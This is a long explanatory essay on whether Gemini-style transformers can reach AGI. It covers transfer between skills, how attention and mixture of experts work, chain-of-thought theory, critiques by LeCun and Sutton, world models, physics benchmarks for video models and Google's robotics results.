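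Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas, and those tuned with reinforcement learning did better than those tuned by imitation. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the models differ in many other ways, but its results are consistent with the experiment's.

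Their explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens the parts of the model's existing behaviour that work, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's way of writing. They measured how far the network's internal activity moved during training. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with imitation. On tasks that need little reasoning, however, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, but the scores were very different, so the size of the shift cannot be the whole explanation.

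The experiment was also more extreme than Gemini's training is likely to be. A model trained only on mathematics for a while gets no practice at its other skills, but Google can include every subject in Gemini's training. Imitation would probably cause smaller losses in Gemini, and gains from transfer would be harder to detect.

Huan and colleagues did not train a model on code alone, so they did not test whether code helps mathematics. According to the formula above, a single small training step on code affects mathematics as much as a step on mathematics affects code. But the gradients change over the many steps of a full training run, so code could help mathematics much more or much less than mathematics helps code.

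Brin asked whether "you can actually get transfer" from images to geometry problems in text. Search Engine Journal reported this as a finding, writing that vision training was contributing to improvements across several capabilities. AlphaGeometry 2 had solved Olympiad geometry from formal descriptions, so a system can reason about a figure without seeing it, though pictures might still help a general model. A fair test would train two models on the same text, add images to the training of only one, and compare them on geometry problems without pictures.

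### Why protein folding is still an exception

Brin named protein folding as one field where Google "obviously" still needs a specialised model. That model is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and, Fortune notes, earned Hassabis a Nobel Prize. Brin did not explain why Gemini had not replaced it, but predicting protein shapes differs from mathematics in several ways that make this unsurprising.

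Much of the evidence about a protein's shape comes from its evolutionary relatives. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 compares many related sequences to find such pairs. This information is in biological databases, and a model would learn little of it from books, websites or code. In the earlier formula, the gradients for prose and for protein shapes probably have little in common.

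The answer is also a set of positions in space, which may have to be right to within the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2's designers built geometry into the network, for example by making it compare distances among three points at a time. A design that already suits the problem needs fewer examples to learn from, and examples were scarce. Laboratories had worked out the shapes of fewer than 200,000 proteins when AlphaFold 2 was trained, while a language model has trillions of words available.

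Cost matters too, because a biologist who wants the shapes of a million proteins has no reason to pay for a model that can also write poetry. A general model could instead call AlphaFold as a tool, so the user would see a single assistant while AlphaFold predicted the shapes. For fusion, which Brin mentioned in the same answer, a large language model is far too slow, because the magnets that hold the hot gas in a reactor may need new commands thousands of times a second.

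The exception may shrink, since Dean wants Gemini to learn from genomic sequences and chemical structures. He said that even a little exposure to such data makes a model much better at understanding more of it later. That would be convergence in biology, but Gemini would have to match AlphaFold's accuracy before it could replace that specialized model.

### How far convergence leads towards AGI

Most definitions of AGI require both breadth and skill, and convergence is progress in breadth. If every ability had needed its own network design, AGI would have required very many inventions. Gemini's progress from the 2025 Olympiad to the Cohen–Lenstra proof is good evidence that mathematics, at least, did not need its own design.

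Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can check the answers. Kilpatrick told Sequoia Capital that he expects the fastest gains in fields where answers are easy to verify. He named mathematics, finance and perhaps science, and predicted a "jagged superintelligence" that would be far ahead of people in some fields before AGI arrives. Much of what people do at work, such as managing a team or calming an angry customer, has no set of correct answers to check against.

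Convergence without transfer would also be a slow way to reach AGI. Developers would have to collect training material for everything people can do, and collect more whenever a new kind of job appeared. With strong transfer, a model could handle many tasks it had not been trained for. The case for AGI therefore depends more on transfer than on convergence, but there is much less controlled evidence for transfer. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, transfer appeared with one training method and often vanished or reversed with another.

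People also keep learning after their schooling ends, and they need far fewer examples than language models do. One of Gemini's leads estimated that a language model needs a thousand times as much data as a highly capable person to reach roughly similar abilities. Another had expected more progress by now on continual learning, which means learning from experience after the main training ends. GPT-5 scored zero on a closely related ability in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Adding more tasks to the training mix would make a model broader but wouldn't fix either weakness.

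## Whether a modified transformer is enough for AGI

Developers may be able to fix both weaknesses within the transformer, or they may need a different design. Brin guessed that something close to a transformer would be enough for AGI. How strong a claim that is depends on what defines a transformer and how much the design can change before it should be called something else.

### How attention works

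A transformer is a stack of layers, usually dozens in a large model. In each layer, attention carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

For attention, the network computes three lists of numbers from each token. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value is the information that gets passed on. If *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, the formula in the 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, is

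Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *d* is the number of entries in a key. The product *QK*ᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key, which is high when the two match well. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for a token is the average of the values, using these weights.

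Suppose a model has read "Ann dropped the cup and it" and has to predict the next word. For simplicity, this example uses only the tokens "cup", "it" and "Ann", and sets *d* to 4. If the query for "it" scores 4 with the key for "cup", 2 with its own key and 0 with the key for "Ann", dividing the scores by √*d*, which is 2, gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

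Suppose the first number in each value records how breakable something is, with 10 for "cup", 0 for "it" and 2 for "Ann". The first number of the output is then 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 2, or 6.83. The position of "it" now holds information about a breakable object, which makes "broke" more likely as the next word. Real models run many such calculations in parallel in every layer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

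In an LLM, each token's query is compared with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, so an input of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 scores. That is about half a million scores for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000, or about a hundred times the work for ten times the input. Computation in the feed-forward networks grows only in proportion to *n*, so attention accounts for little of the computation for a short question but most of it for a long enough document.

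### Mixture of experts and other changes

Brin gave mixture of experts as his example of how transformers have changed. In this variant, a layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small learned function called a router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. The layer then combines their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

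A model might have eight experts of 10 billion parameters each, counted over all its layers, and another 5 billion parameters that every token uses, for a total of 8 × 10 + 5 = 85 billion. If the router selects two experts for each token, each token uses only 2 × 10 + 5 = 25 billion parameters. It then needs about 29% of the calculation it would need if all the parameters were active, but the computer still has to hold all 85 billion in memory.

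The router chooses experts anew for every token in every layer, and the specialities that emerge in training often do not match subjects such as law or cooking. Search Engine Journal's description of the technique, as sending specific tasks to specialised experts, leaves this out. The technique also predates the transformer by at least a few months. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and is now one of Gemini's leads, published a language model with such layers in January 2017.

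Other parts have changed too:

| Part | Transformer of 2017 | Common in recent published designs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Translating sentences | Continuing any sequence of tokens |
| Structure | One stack for the original sentence, another for the translation | A single stack |
| Size | 213 million parameters in the larger version | Up to a trillion or more, with only some active for each token |
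| Attention | Covers the whole sentence in every layer | Covers only nearby tokens in some layers |
| Word order | A fixed pattern of waves added to the input | A rotation of queries and keys that depends on position |
| Training | Pairs of translated sentences | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning |

The last row may matter most. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have started to use as much computing power as next-token prediction, or more. The formula for attention has stayed the same through all of these changes.

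### When a transformer stops being one

One possible test is whether attention still moves most of the information between tokens. The best-known alternatives that would fail it are state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, which process tokens one at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. In the simplest version, *h*ₜ = *Ah*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is the new token, *h*ₜ is the updated summary, and *A* and *B* are learned tables. Each token takes the same amount of computation however many came before it, so total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Genewein and colleagues think such designs could let a system run indefinitely on a live stream of data.

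But a fixed-size summary cannot hold everything. If a user asks for a phone number from 300 pages back, a transformer still has the keys and values for those digits in memory. A state-space model can give the number only if its summary still contains it.

Some developers combine the two. Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. It fails the test, although an engineer who knew transformers would recognise most of its other parts. If a system like Jamba became AGI, both Brin and someone who had bet against transformers could reasonably say they had guessed right.

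Genewein and colleagues instead call a change an evolution of the current paradigm if a large research community is already working on it with leading models, and they discuss Mamba under this heading. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture or a new procedure for adjusting the parameters. Brin's "something close to that" seems to cover most evolutions and exclude most shifts.

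### Why writing out the steps helps

Models also improved a great deal when people changed how they used the network. In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al.) tested the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems. Without any change to its parameters, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family improved from 17.7% to 78.7% correct on one set and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder one. The phrase led the model to write out its reasoning steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers no longer need the phrase because they now train models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

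A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of calculations one after another before it produces a token, however hard the question is. Extra words let it do more of these calculations before it answers, so they can help even when the question already contains all the information.

Suppose a spreadsheet has 10,000 cells, each set to "true" or "false" by a rule that refers to cells further up. To find the value of the last cell, you generally have to work out the others in order, and mathematicians know of no shortcut that works for every such spreadsheet. A network with 60 layers cannot fit 10,000 dependent steps into a single pass. But if it writes down each value as it goes, each new pass can use attention to retrieve the earlier values and only has to compute the next one.

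In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that has to answer at once can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. If it can first write out intermediate steps, and the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The spreadsheet problem can be solved with these steps but, if complexity theorists' standard assumptions are right, not without them.

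This result concerns what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may never find that setting. Long chains also take a lot of computation, since every written step lengthens the input to attention. Still, the theory removes one objection to transformers, that a network of fixed depth is too shallow for general reasoning.

Brin was enthusiastic about reasoning models in May 2025, when they were less than a year old. He told Kantrowitz that AIs are "much stronger once you add that capability", and compared it to people thinking before they speak. Hassabis said that DeepMind's chess and Go programs were at roughly master level when they played the first move they generated, and that giving them time to search added more than 600 Elo points. A player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97%. Brin recalled that matching this gain through training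 alone would have taken 5,000 times as much training. Those programs searched through possible moves and wrote no text, so the figures do not apply to Gemini, but in both cases extra computation at the time of answering makes up for what the network cannot do in one pass.

### What is still missing

Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that human-level AGI will not come from the present method of training a large transformer on human data, tuning it, freezing its parameters, and then letting it reason and use tools. They say researchers are working frantically on the missing capabilities, which include learning after deployment, nearly unlimited context and robust decisions in interactive environments. Gemini's leads also want models to learn more from each example.

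Learning after deployment, or continual learning, is difficult partly because of negative transfer. If a company kept training a model on each new conversation, the training could damage older skills the model no longer practised, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of successive tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a far simpler linear network. The researchers prevented much of the loss by regularly resetting a few units that contributed little. The networks were small and were not transformers, so the experiment is better evidence about standard training methods than about Gemini.

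Another approach is to leave the parameters unchanged and save notes that the model can look up later. In the May 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, one of Gemini's leads hoped for a model that improves through experience by updating a knowledge base. Examples already existed, but they were not yet good enough for everyone to want the feature on. The leads thought this might be possible within a year. Notes can easily record how a client likes to receive invoices, but it is less clear that they can replace the skill a person gains from months of practice.

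Long context would make the notes more useful because the model could read more of them at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already accept a million tokens in 2024, the length of several long novels, but accepting a text is easier than using all of it. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in different words. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, though current models probably do better. A system can also search a database and load only the relevant passages, which avoids the quadratic growth in computation but depends on finding the right ones.

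On data efficiency, one of Gemini's leads contrasted the billion or so words a person might hear in a lifetime with the trillions on which a model trains. A colleague objected that evolution has, in effect, trained people before they are born. The lead answered that the "source code" for a person is quite small. The human genome has three billion letters, which at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, and this supports the lead's answer.

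Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and the best-known critic of LLMs, counts the data differently. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports his comparison between the text used to train an LLM, which would take a person half a million years to read, and the experience of a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun usually assumes that the eyes send the brain around two megabytes a second. Over 16,000 hours that comes to about 115 trillion bytes, so by this count the child has taken in roughly as much data as the largest sets of training text contain.

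The calculation does not measure how much of what the child sees is useful. Blind children receive almost none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason, so the number of bytes cannot fully explain how children learn.

The evidence on planning is the most mixed. LeCun has long argued that LLMs must fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001, the probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. Hassabis similarly told Kantrowitz that errors in a model of the world can compound over longer plans.

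The formula assumes that a model never notices and corrects a mistake. Results from 2026 show that this is wrong for at least some kinds of work. Genewein and colleagues list the port of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also list the Navier–Stokes proof and the discovery of nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Even a very low error rate would have ruined projects this long if the errors had gone uncorrected.

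In all three cases the AI could get reliable feedback on its work. A compiler rejects faulty code, a proof checker rejects an invalid step, and an attack on a computer either works or fails. Genewein and colleagues say that models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, citing two studies from 2025. In one, Ruoss and colleagues gave leading models up to 512 recorded episodes of expert play in chess, Atari games and other tasks. The models rarely reached the experts' level, and extra examples often made little difference. Those models are now out of date, but the results suggest that skill at long software projects may not carry over to situations where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

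### Whether the missing parts need a new paradigm

Genewein and colleagues agree that the basic recipe is insufficient, but they think the current paradigm may evolve "relatively smoothly" towards AGI and beyond. These views are compatible because developers keep adding to the recipe. They have already added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, and memory and continual learning could be next.

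Genewein and colleagues also say that some problems might require major changes, particularly if the fault lies in training on data that somebody else collected. One candidate is a problem with learning to act by imitating others. Suppose a model trains on medical records that leave out the scans the doctors looked at. It learns that a prescription for antibiotics usually means the patient has pneumonia, which is correct when a doctor wrote the prescription. When the model prescribes antibiotics on a guess, it may then treat its own prescription as evidence of pneumonia. More records of the same kind would not help. The model has to act and find out what happens, which reinforcement learning allows. They report that this and the other problems on their list have eased somewhat as models have advanced, but they do not know whether that will continue.

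Hassabis said in May 2025 that AGI "may require one or two more new breakthroughs", and he thought Deep Think might be part of one. He also wanted more accurate world models and systems that could invent a conjecture or a physical theory, as well as solve problems people had posed. He has since brought his forecast for AGI forward, but he does not seem to have updated the number of breakthroughs. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. According to The Paper, he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck in April and said in October that he saw no insurmountable obstacles, though he was then discussing AI's benefits in health. His decision to bring the forecast forward suggests that he expects the missing pieces soon, whether or not he would still call them breakthroughs.

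In the May 2025 interview, Brin guessed that better algorithms would matter more than additional computing power, as they had in simulating bodies moving under gravity. He was therefore not predicting that Google could reach AGI just by building a larger Gemini.

Some people at Google had hoped for more radical designs by now. One of Gemini's leads had imagined a "much more organic" architecture and was surprised that today's mixture-of-experts models are all so similar in structure. Another replied that the current approach was working quite well. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a leading laboratory has little reason to risk a different approach while LLMs still turn more computing power into better results. It also argues that if progress stalled, the laboratories would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then resume.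 On this view, a critic could be right about the limits of LLMs but wrong about when AGI will arrive. The argument depends on at least one of those ideas working at scale, which nobody can know until someone tries it.

### The case against language models

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to what LLMs learn from. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen and adjusts when it is wrong. He also argued that an LLM has no real goal, so nothing in the world can show it that it chose badly. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that people often cite in favour of LLMs, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He suspects that LLMs will be beaten in the same way, because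 they depend so heavily on human writing.

The 2026 results weaken part of this case. A model rewarded for valid proofs or working programs has a goal in Sutton's sense, and it can find solutions no person had written down. Developers now use a large share of their computing power for this kind of training. But models still start from human text, and their parameters still stop changing before release. Sutton wants a system that keeps learning from its own experience, and no one has yet shown that a leading LLM can do this well.

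LeCun's argument is mainly about the physical world. He left Meta after 12 years to found AMI and raised a reported $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In January, NYU (2026), where he is a professor, summarised his warning that the industry's emphasis on LLMs could stall progress towards real intelligence. *LeCun at RAISE* (French Tech Journal, 2026) reports that in July he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video from industrial sensors. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (ITHome, 2026) gives his favourite comparison, that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person could.

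His explanation is that text is unusually easy to predict because its vocabulary is limited, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. The possibilities for the next second of video can't be listed this way, and most of the detail in it, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and irrelevant.

At an event in Seoul in October, LeCun said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), a Korean report. The proofs and programs of 2026 therefore do not refute him, although they do refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat their training data. To answer LeCun, developers would have to show similar progress in robotics or other work where the data is messy and no program can check the result.

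LeCun objects to predicting tokens, and Sutton objects to models that learn from human text and then stop learning. Both objections would apply just as much to a version of Gemini built on Mamba, so neither is an argument against transformers. In 2025, LeCun's own team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system for predicting video whose main parts are transformers. LeCun could therefore be right about language models even if Brin is right about transformers.

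## World models and acting in the physical world

LeCun and Brin agree that an AI able to do anything a person can must be able to predict the physical world. At AGI House, Brin said that "world models are key" to this wider kind of AGI. Search Engine Journal quoted him as saying that a system that acts has to "dream, imagine what's going to happen in the world". They disagree about what the predictions should look like. Brin called world models "like video, basically", while LeCun thinks that predicting every detail of a video wastes most of the effort.

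### How a robot could use a world model

A world model predicts what would happen if a robot took a given action, based on what the robot has observed so far. A second program, the planner, runs the model once for each possible action and picks the one with the best predicted result.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a full cup of coffee by the handle, the rim or the body. Its designers have assigned 10 points to a clean lift, −5 to a spill and −50 to a dropped cup (these numbers are invented). The world model takes the camera image and one of the grips, and returns a probability for each outcome.

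| Grip | Clean lift | Spill | Drop | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 80% | 15% | 5% | 4.75 |
| Rim | 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.75 |
| Body | 90% | 1% | 9% | 4.45 |

The last column is the sum Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′), where *s* is the present situation, *a* the action, *s*′ a possible outcome and *V* its value in points. The body grip is the most likely to work, but the planner chooses the handle because the penalty for a drop is so large. Once the hand has moved a few centimetres, the robot takes a new picture and repeats the calculation, which lets it correct small errors.

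Choosing well depends on estimating small probabilities accurately. If the handle is wet, the true chance of a drop might be 10% and of a clean lift 75%. Gripping the handle is then worth only 1.75 points, and the robot should have gripped the body. A robot whose model had never learned that wet handles slip would choose wrongly, however realistic the model's pictures were.

### Video, simulation and prediction without pictures

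Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo turn a description or a picture into a finished clip, but they are awkward tools for a planner. A request for a video of a robot picking up a cup will usually produce one in which the robot succeeds, because that is what the request described. A planner has to predict failures too, and it has to specify the grip more exactly than a sentence can.

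An interactive simulator generates the scene as the user moves through it, so each action affects what comes next. Google's simulator Genie 3, from 2025, produced 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a conference abstract. Google introduced its successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*) and opened it to some paying subscribers three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

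According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page, Gemini Omni keeps the simulation close to how real things look and behave, while other Gemini models do the reasoning that keeps it coherent. Objects can still change or drift during a session. Sessions last about a minute, apparently less than with Genie 3, so they are long enough to practise picking up a cup but too short to practise cooking dinner.

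Google wants agents to train in these simulated worlds, where their mistakes do no physical damage. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan for a robot's task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation ran. Google gives no figures for how often the same plan would produce the same results on a real robot. That comparison matters because an agent trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors, so if simulated cups never slip, the agent may not learn to grip them firmly.

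LeCun's approach predicts lists of numbers rather than pictures. A network called an encoder turns each image into a list, and a second network predicts the list for the next moment from the current list and an action. The list for the cup might record its position and tilt but leave out the reflections on its surface. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted list is close to the goal's list.

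This kind of training fails if the encoder turns every image into the same list, because the predictions are then perfect but useless. V-JEPA 2, the system LeCun's team built at Meta, prevents this by training its predictor to match the output of a second encoder, a copy of the first that changes only slowly.

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Its developers tested it on robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, where it picked up objects and put them down in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes using Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia. However, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, so the system did not determine on its own that it had to grasp an object before moving it.

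### What Google has published about Gemini Omni

Brin's example of a world model was Gemini Omni. He said it was "just the same" as Gemini and "trains exactly the same way", with all the text included, though he admitted that his audience had probably spent more time with it than he had.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers the first version, partly supports his claim. Omni Flash is a transformer that Google trained on text, images, audio and video, with captions describing the audio and video at several levels of detail. The card does not give the proportions of these data types or the error that training reduces, so outsiders cannot check whether "exactly" is accurate.

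Koray Kavukcuoglu described the same step in the conversation that The Transcript Desk published. He said Google made a "true world model" by jointly training the original Gemini, which mostly understood things and wrote text, and Veo, which turned text into video. He also said that a world model should be able to run a simulation forward and base its decisions on the result. The card describes Omni Flash as a tool for making and editing videos and mentions no planner that uses them to choose an action, so the model meets only the first part of Kavukcuoglu's standard so far.

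Google claimed at launch that Omni had a better intuitive understanding of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. The model card also lists simulating real-world physics among the model's uses, but it contains no measurements. The evaluations Google promises for later cover generating and editing video and images. According to the card, the model has difficulty with complex motion and with keeping a scene consistent through repeated edits.

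Oriol Vinyals gave object consistency as a more specific example of progress. In older systems, an object would often disappear when it turned, and researchers had to plan for consistency by hand. He said consistency now emerges from training at scale on more varied data. This matters because a planner can't work with a cup that vanishes, but keeping the cup in the scene is much easier than predicting whether it will slip.

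### Whether video models learn physics

Sundar Pichai said world models are taking AI from predicting text to simulating reality, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026). Several research groups have tested whether video models simulate reality or only imitate its appearance.

For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of dominoes toppling. They filmed each event twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. The models had to continue each video from the three-second mark. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and the real recording. A score of 100% means the generated video matches the recording as closely as a second recording of the same event does.

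Google's VideoPoet did best, with 29.5%. Sora scored 10%, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. The scoring is strict, since a model that moves the camera loses points even if the objects behave correctly. Within months, the Chinese company Sand AI reported 56% for its model Magi-1.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of such failures by training video models on up to three million simulated clips of simple shapes moving and colliding. The models were accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of the training clips and badly wrong outside it, and neither larger models nor more clips solved the problem. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. It seemed to copy the most similar training clip and to give colour more weight than shape.

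Although more training data had not helped, increasing the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60 reduced the share of physically abnormal videos from 67% to 10% in scenes with several kinds of object. Google can train on an enormous variety of real video, so Omni may handle most everyday events well even if it has learned no general laws. It would then be least reliable in unusual situations, where a robot most needs a prediction.

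Models that predict in an internal space have a mixed record too. Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) borrowed a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that should be impossible. They showed V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, pairs of clips. One clip in each pair showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On the IntPhys test, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip 98% of the time. Later that year Meta released IntPhys 2, which has more complicated scenes. The best models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people were right almost every time.

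All of these tests are older than Omni and Genie 4, so they don't measure Google's newest models. But they show that realistic pictures are poor evidence of accurate physics, and most of what Google has released about both models is realistic pictures.

### Whether an agent can do without a world model

Accurate world models are hard to build, so some researchers have hoped to avoid them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can simply look and react. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent cannot become general in this way without learning a world model.

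Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The probabilities never change, the agent always has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as *n* subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it falls short. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

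|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11, 0.075 when *n* is 101 and 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. An agent that can achieve longer goals must have learned a more accurate model.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot must grip a cup by the handle 100 times, and its first move commits it to aiming for either more than *k* successful grips or at most *k*. If the grip works 80% of the time, a good agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 95, and it will switch somewhere around 80. An observer can vary *k* to find the switching point, and so learn the probability without looking inside the agent.

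Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agent mastered longer goals.

Agents that optimize only for the immediate result are an exception. To choose the best grip for a single lift, a robot has to rank the handle above the rim, but it does not need to estimate that the handle works 80% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent of this kind.

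A real kitchen does not meet the theorem's conditions, because a robot cannot see how much coffee is in a closed cup. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden facts. The bound is also loose for rare events, so a fairly capable agent could still be badly wrong about how often cups slip. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

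The result supports Brin's view that a system must have a world model to do everything a person can, but not his description of world models as video models, because an agent could satisfy the theorem without generating a picture.

### Seeing what is there

A robot has to see a cup correctly before it can predict what will happen to it. The best models usually succeed at this kind of task but are not fully reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group have no steam rising from them.

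The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and every variant in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text, perhaps because reasoning cannot recover a detail the model missed.

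Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions. But even 97% is low for a robot that makes many successive judgements, because errors accumulate, as in LeCun's argument about long answers. At that rate, the robot would get 20 judgements in a row right only 54% of the time, unless it noticed some of its mistakes and looked again.

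Models do worse on tests that require more careful looking. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems that involve scanning a picture or following something through it, such as counting separate regions. In July the best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of them (11%), while three people averaged 96%. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions from November, models also showed consistent weaknesses at things people see easily.

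*Seeking in Space* (2026) tests models in a situation closer to a robot's, because they have to explore a space before answering questions about it. Some questions come in pairs. If a lamp is on the left for someone standing at the sofa and facing the table, it must be on the right for someone at the table facing the sofa. Leading commercial models contradicted themselves on 10% to 37% of these pairs, compared with 75% for guessing. When the models followed an ideal route instead of choosing their own, three of the best contradicted themselves less than 2.5% of the time. That figure also includes distance comparisons, which they rarely got wrong anyway, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the difficulty is in deciding where to look.

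### How far robots have come

Google already uses Gemini to control robots. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a system that can control a humanoid robot's whole body, from its feet to its fingertips. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics*, one model makes the plan and another turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. The second model can act without first generating a video of each option, so it does not need a planner like the one in the coffee example. If Richens and colleagues' result extends to robots, a version of this model that was good enough at long tasks would still contain a world model.

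In one demonstration, a humanoid called Apollo 2 followed a single instruction to put away a watering can. It fetched the can from a table, carried it to some shelves and stooped to place it in a bin near the floor. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026) also cites other news reports that Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, tied a rubbish bag in 44% and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%. A smaller version can learn to control an unfamiliar robot from fewer than 200 examples in a few hours.

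*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) called the planning model "a step change in video understanding". The Next Web described a developer briefing in which the model tracked its own progress on a live video feed. But a robot that understands that a bag is still open may be unable to close it.

A robot can often try again after failing. If it had a 40% chance of succeeding with the ziplock bag on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, as long as the failures were independent and did not damage the bag. But it cannot undo some failures, such as dropping a cup, and three attempts take three times as long. The robots were already slow, pausing over movements that people make without thinking.

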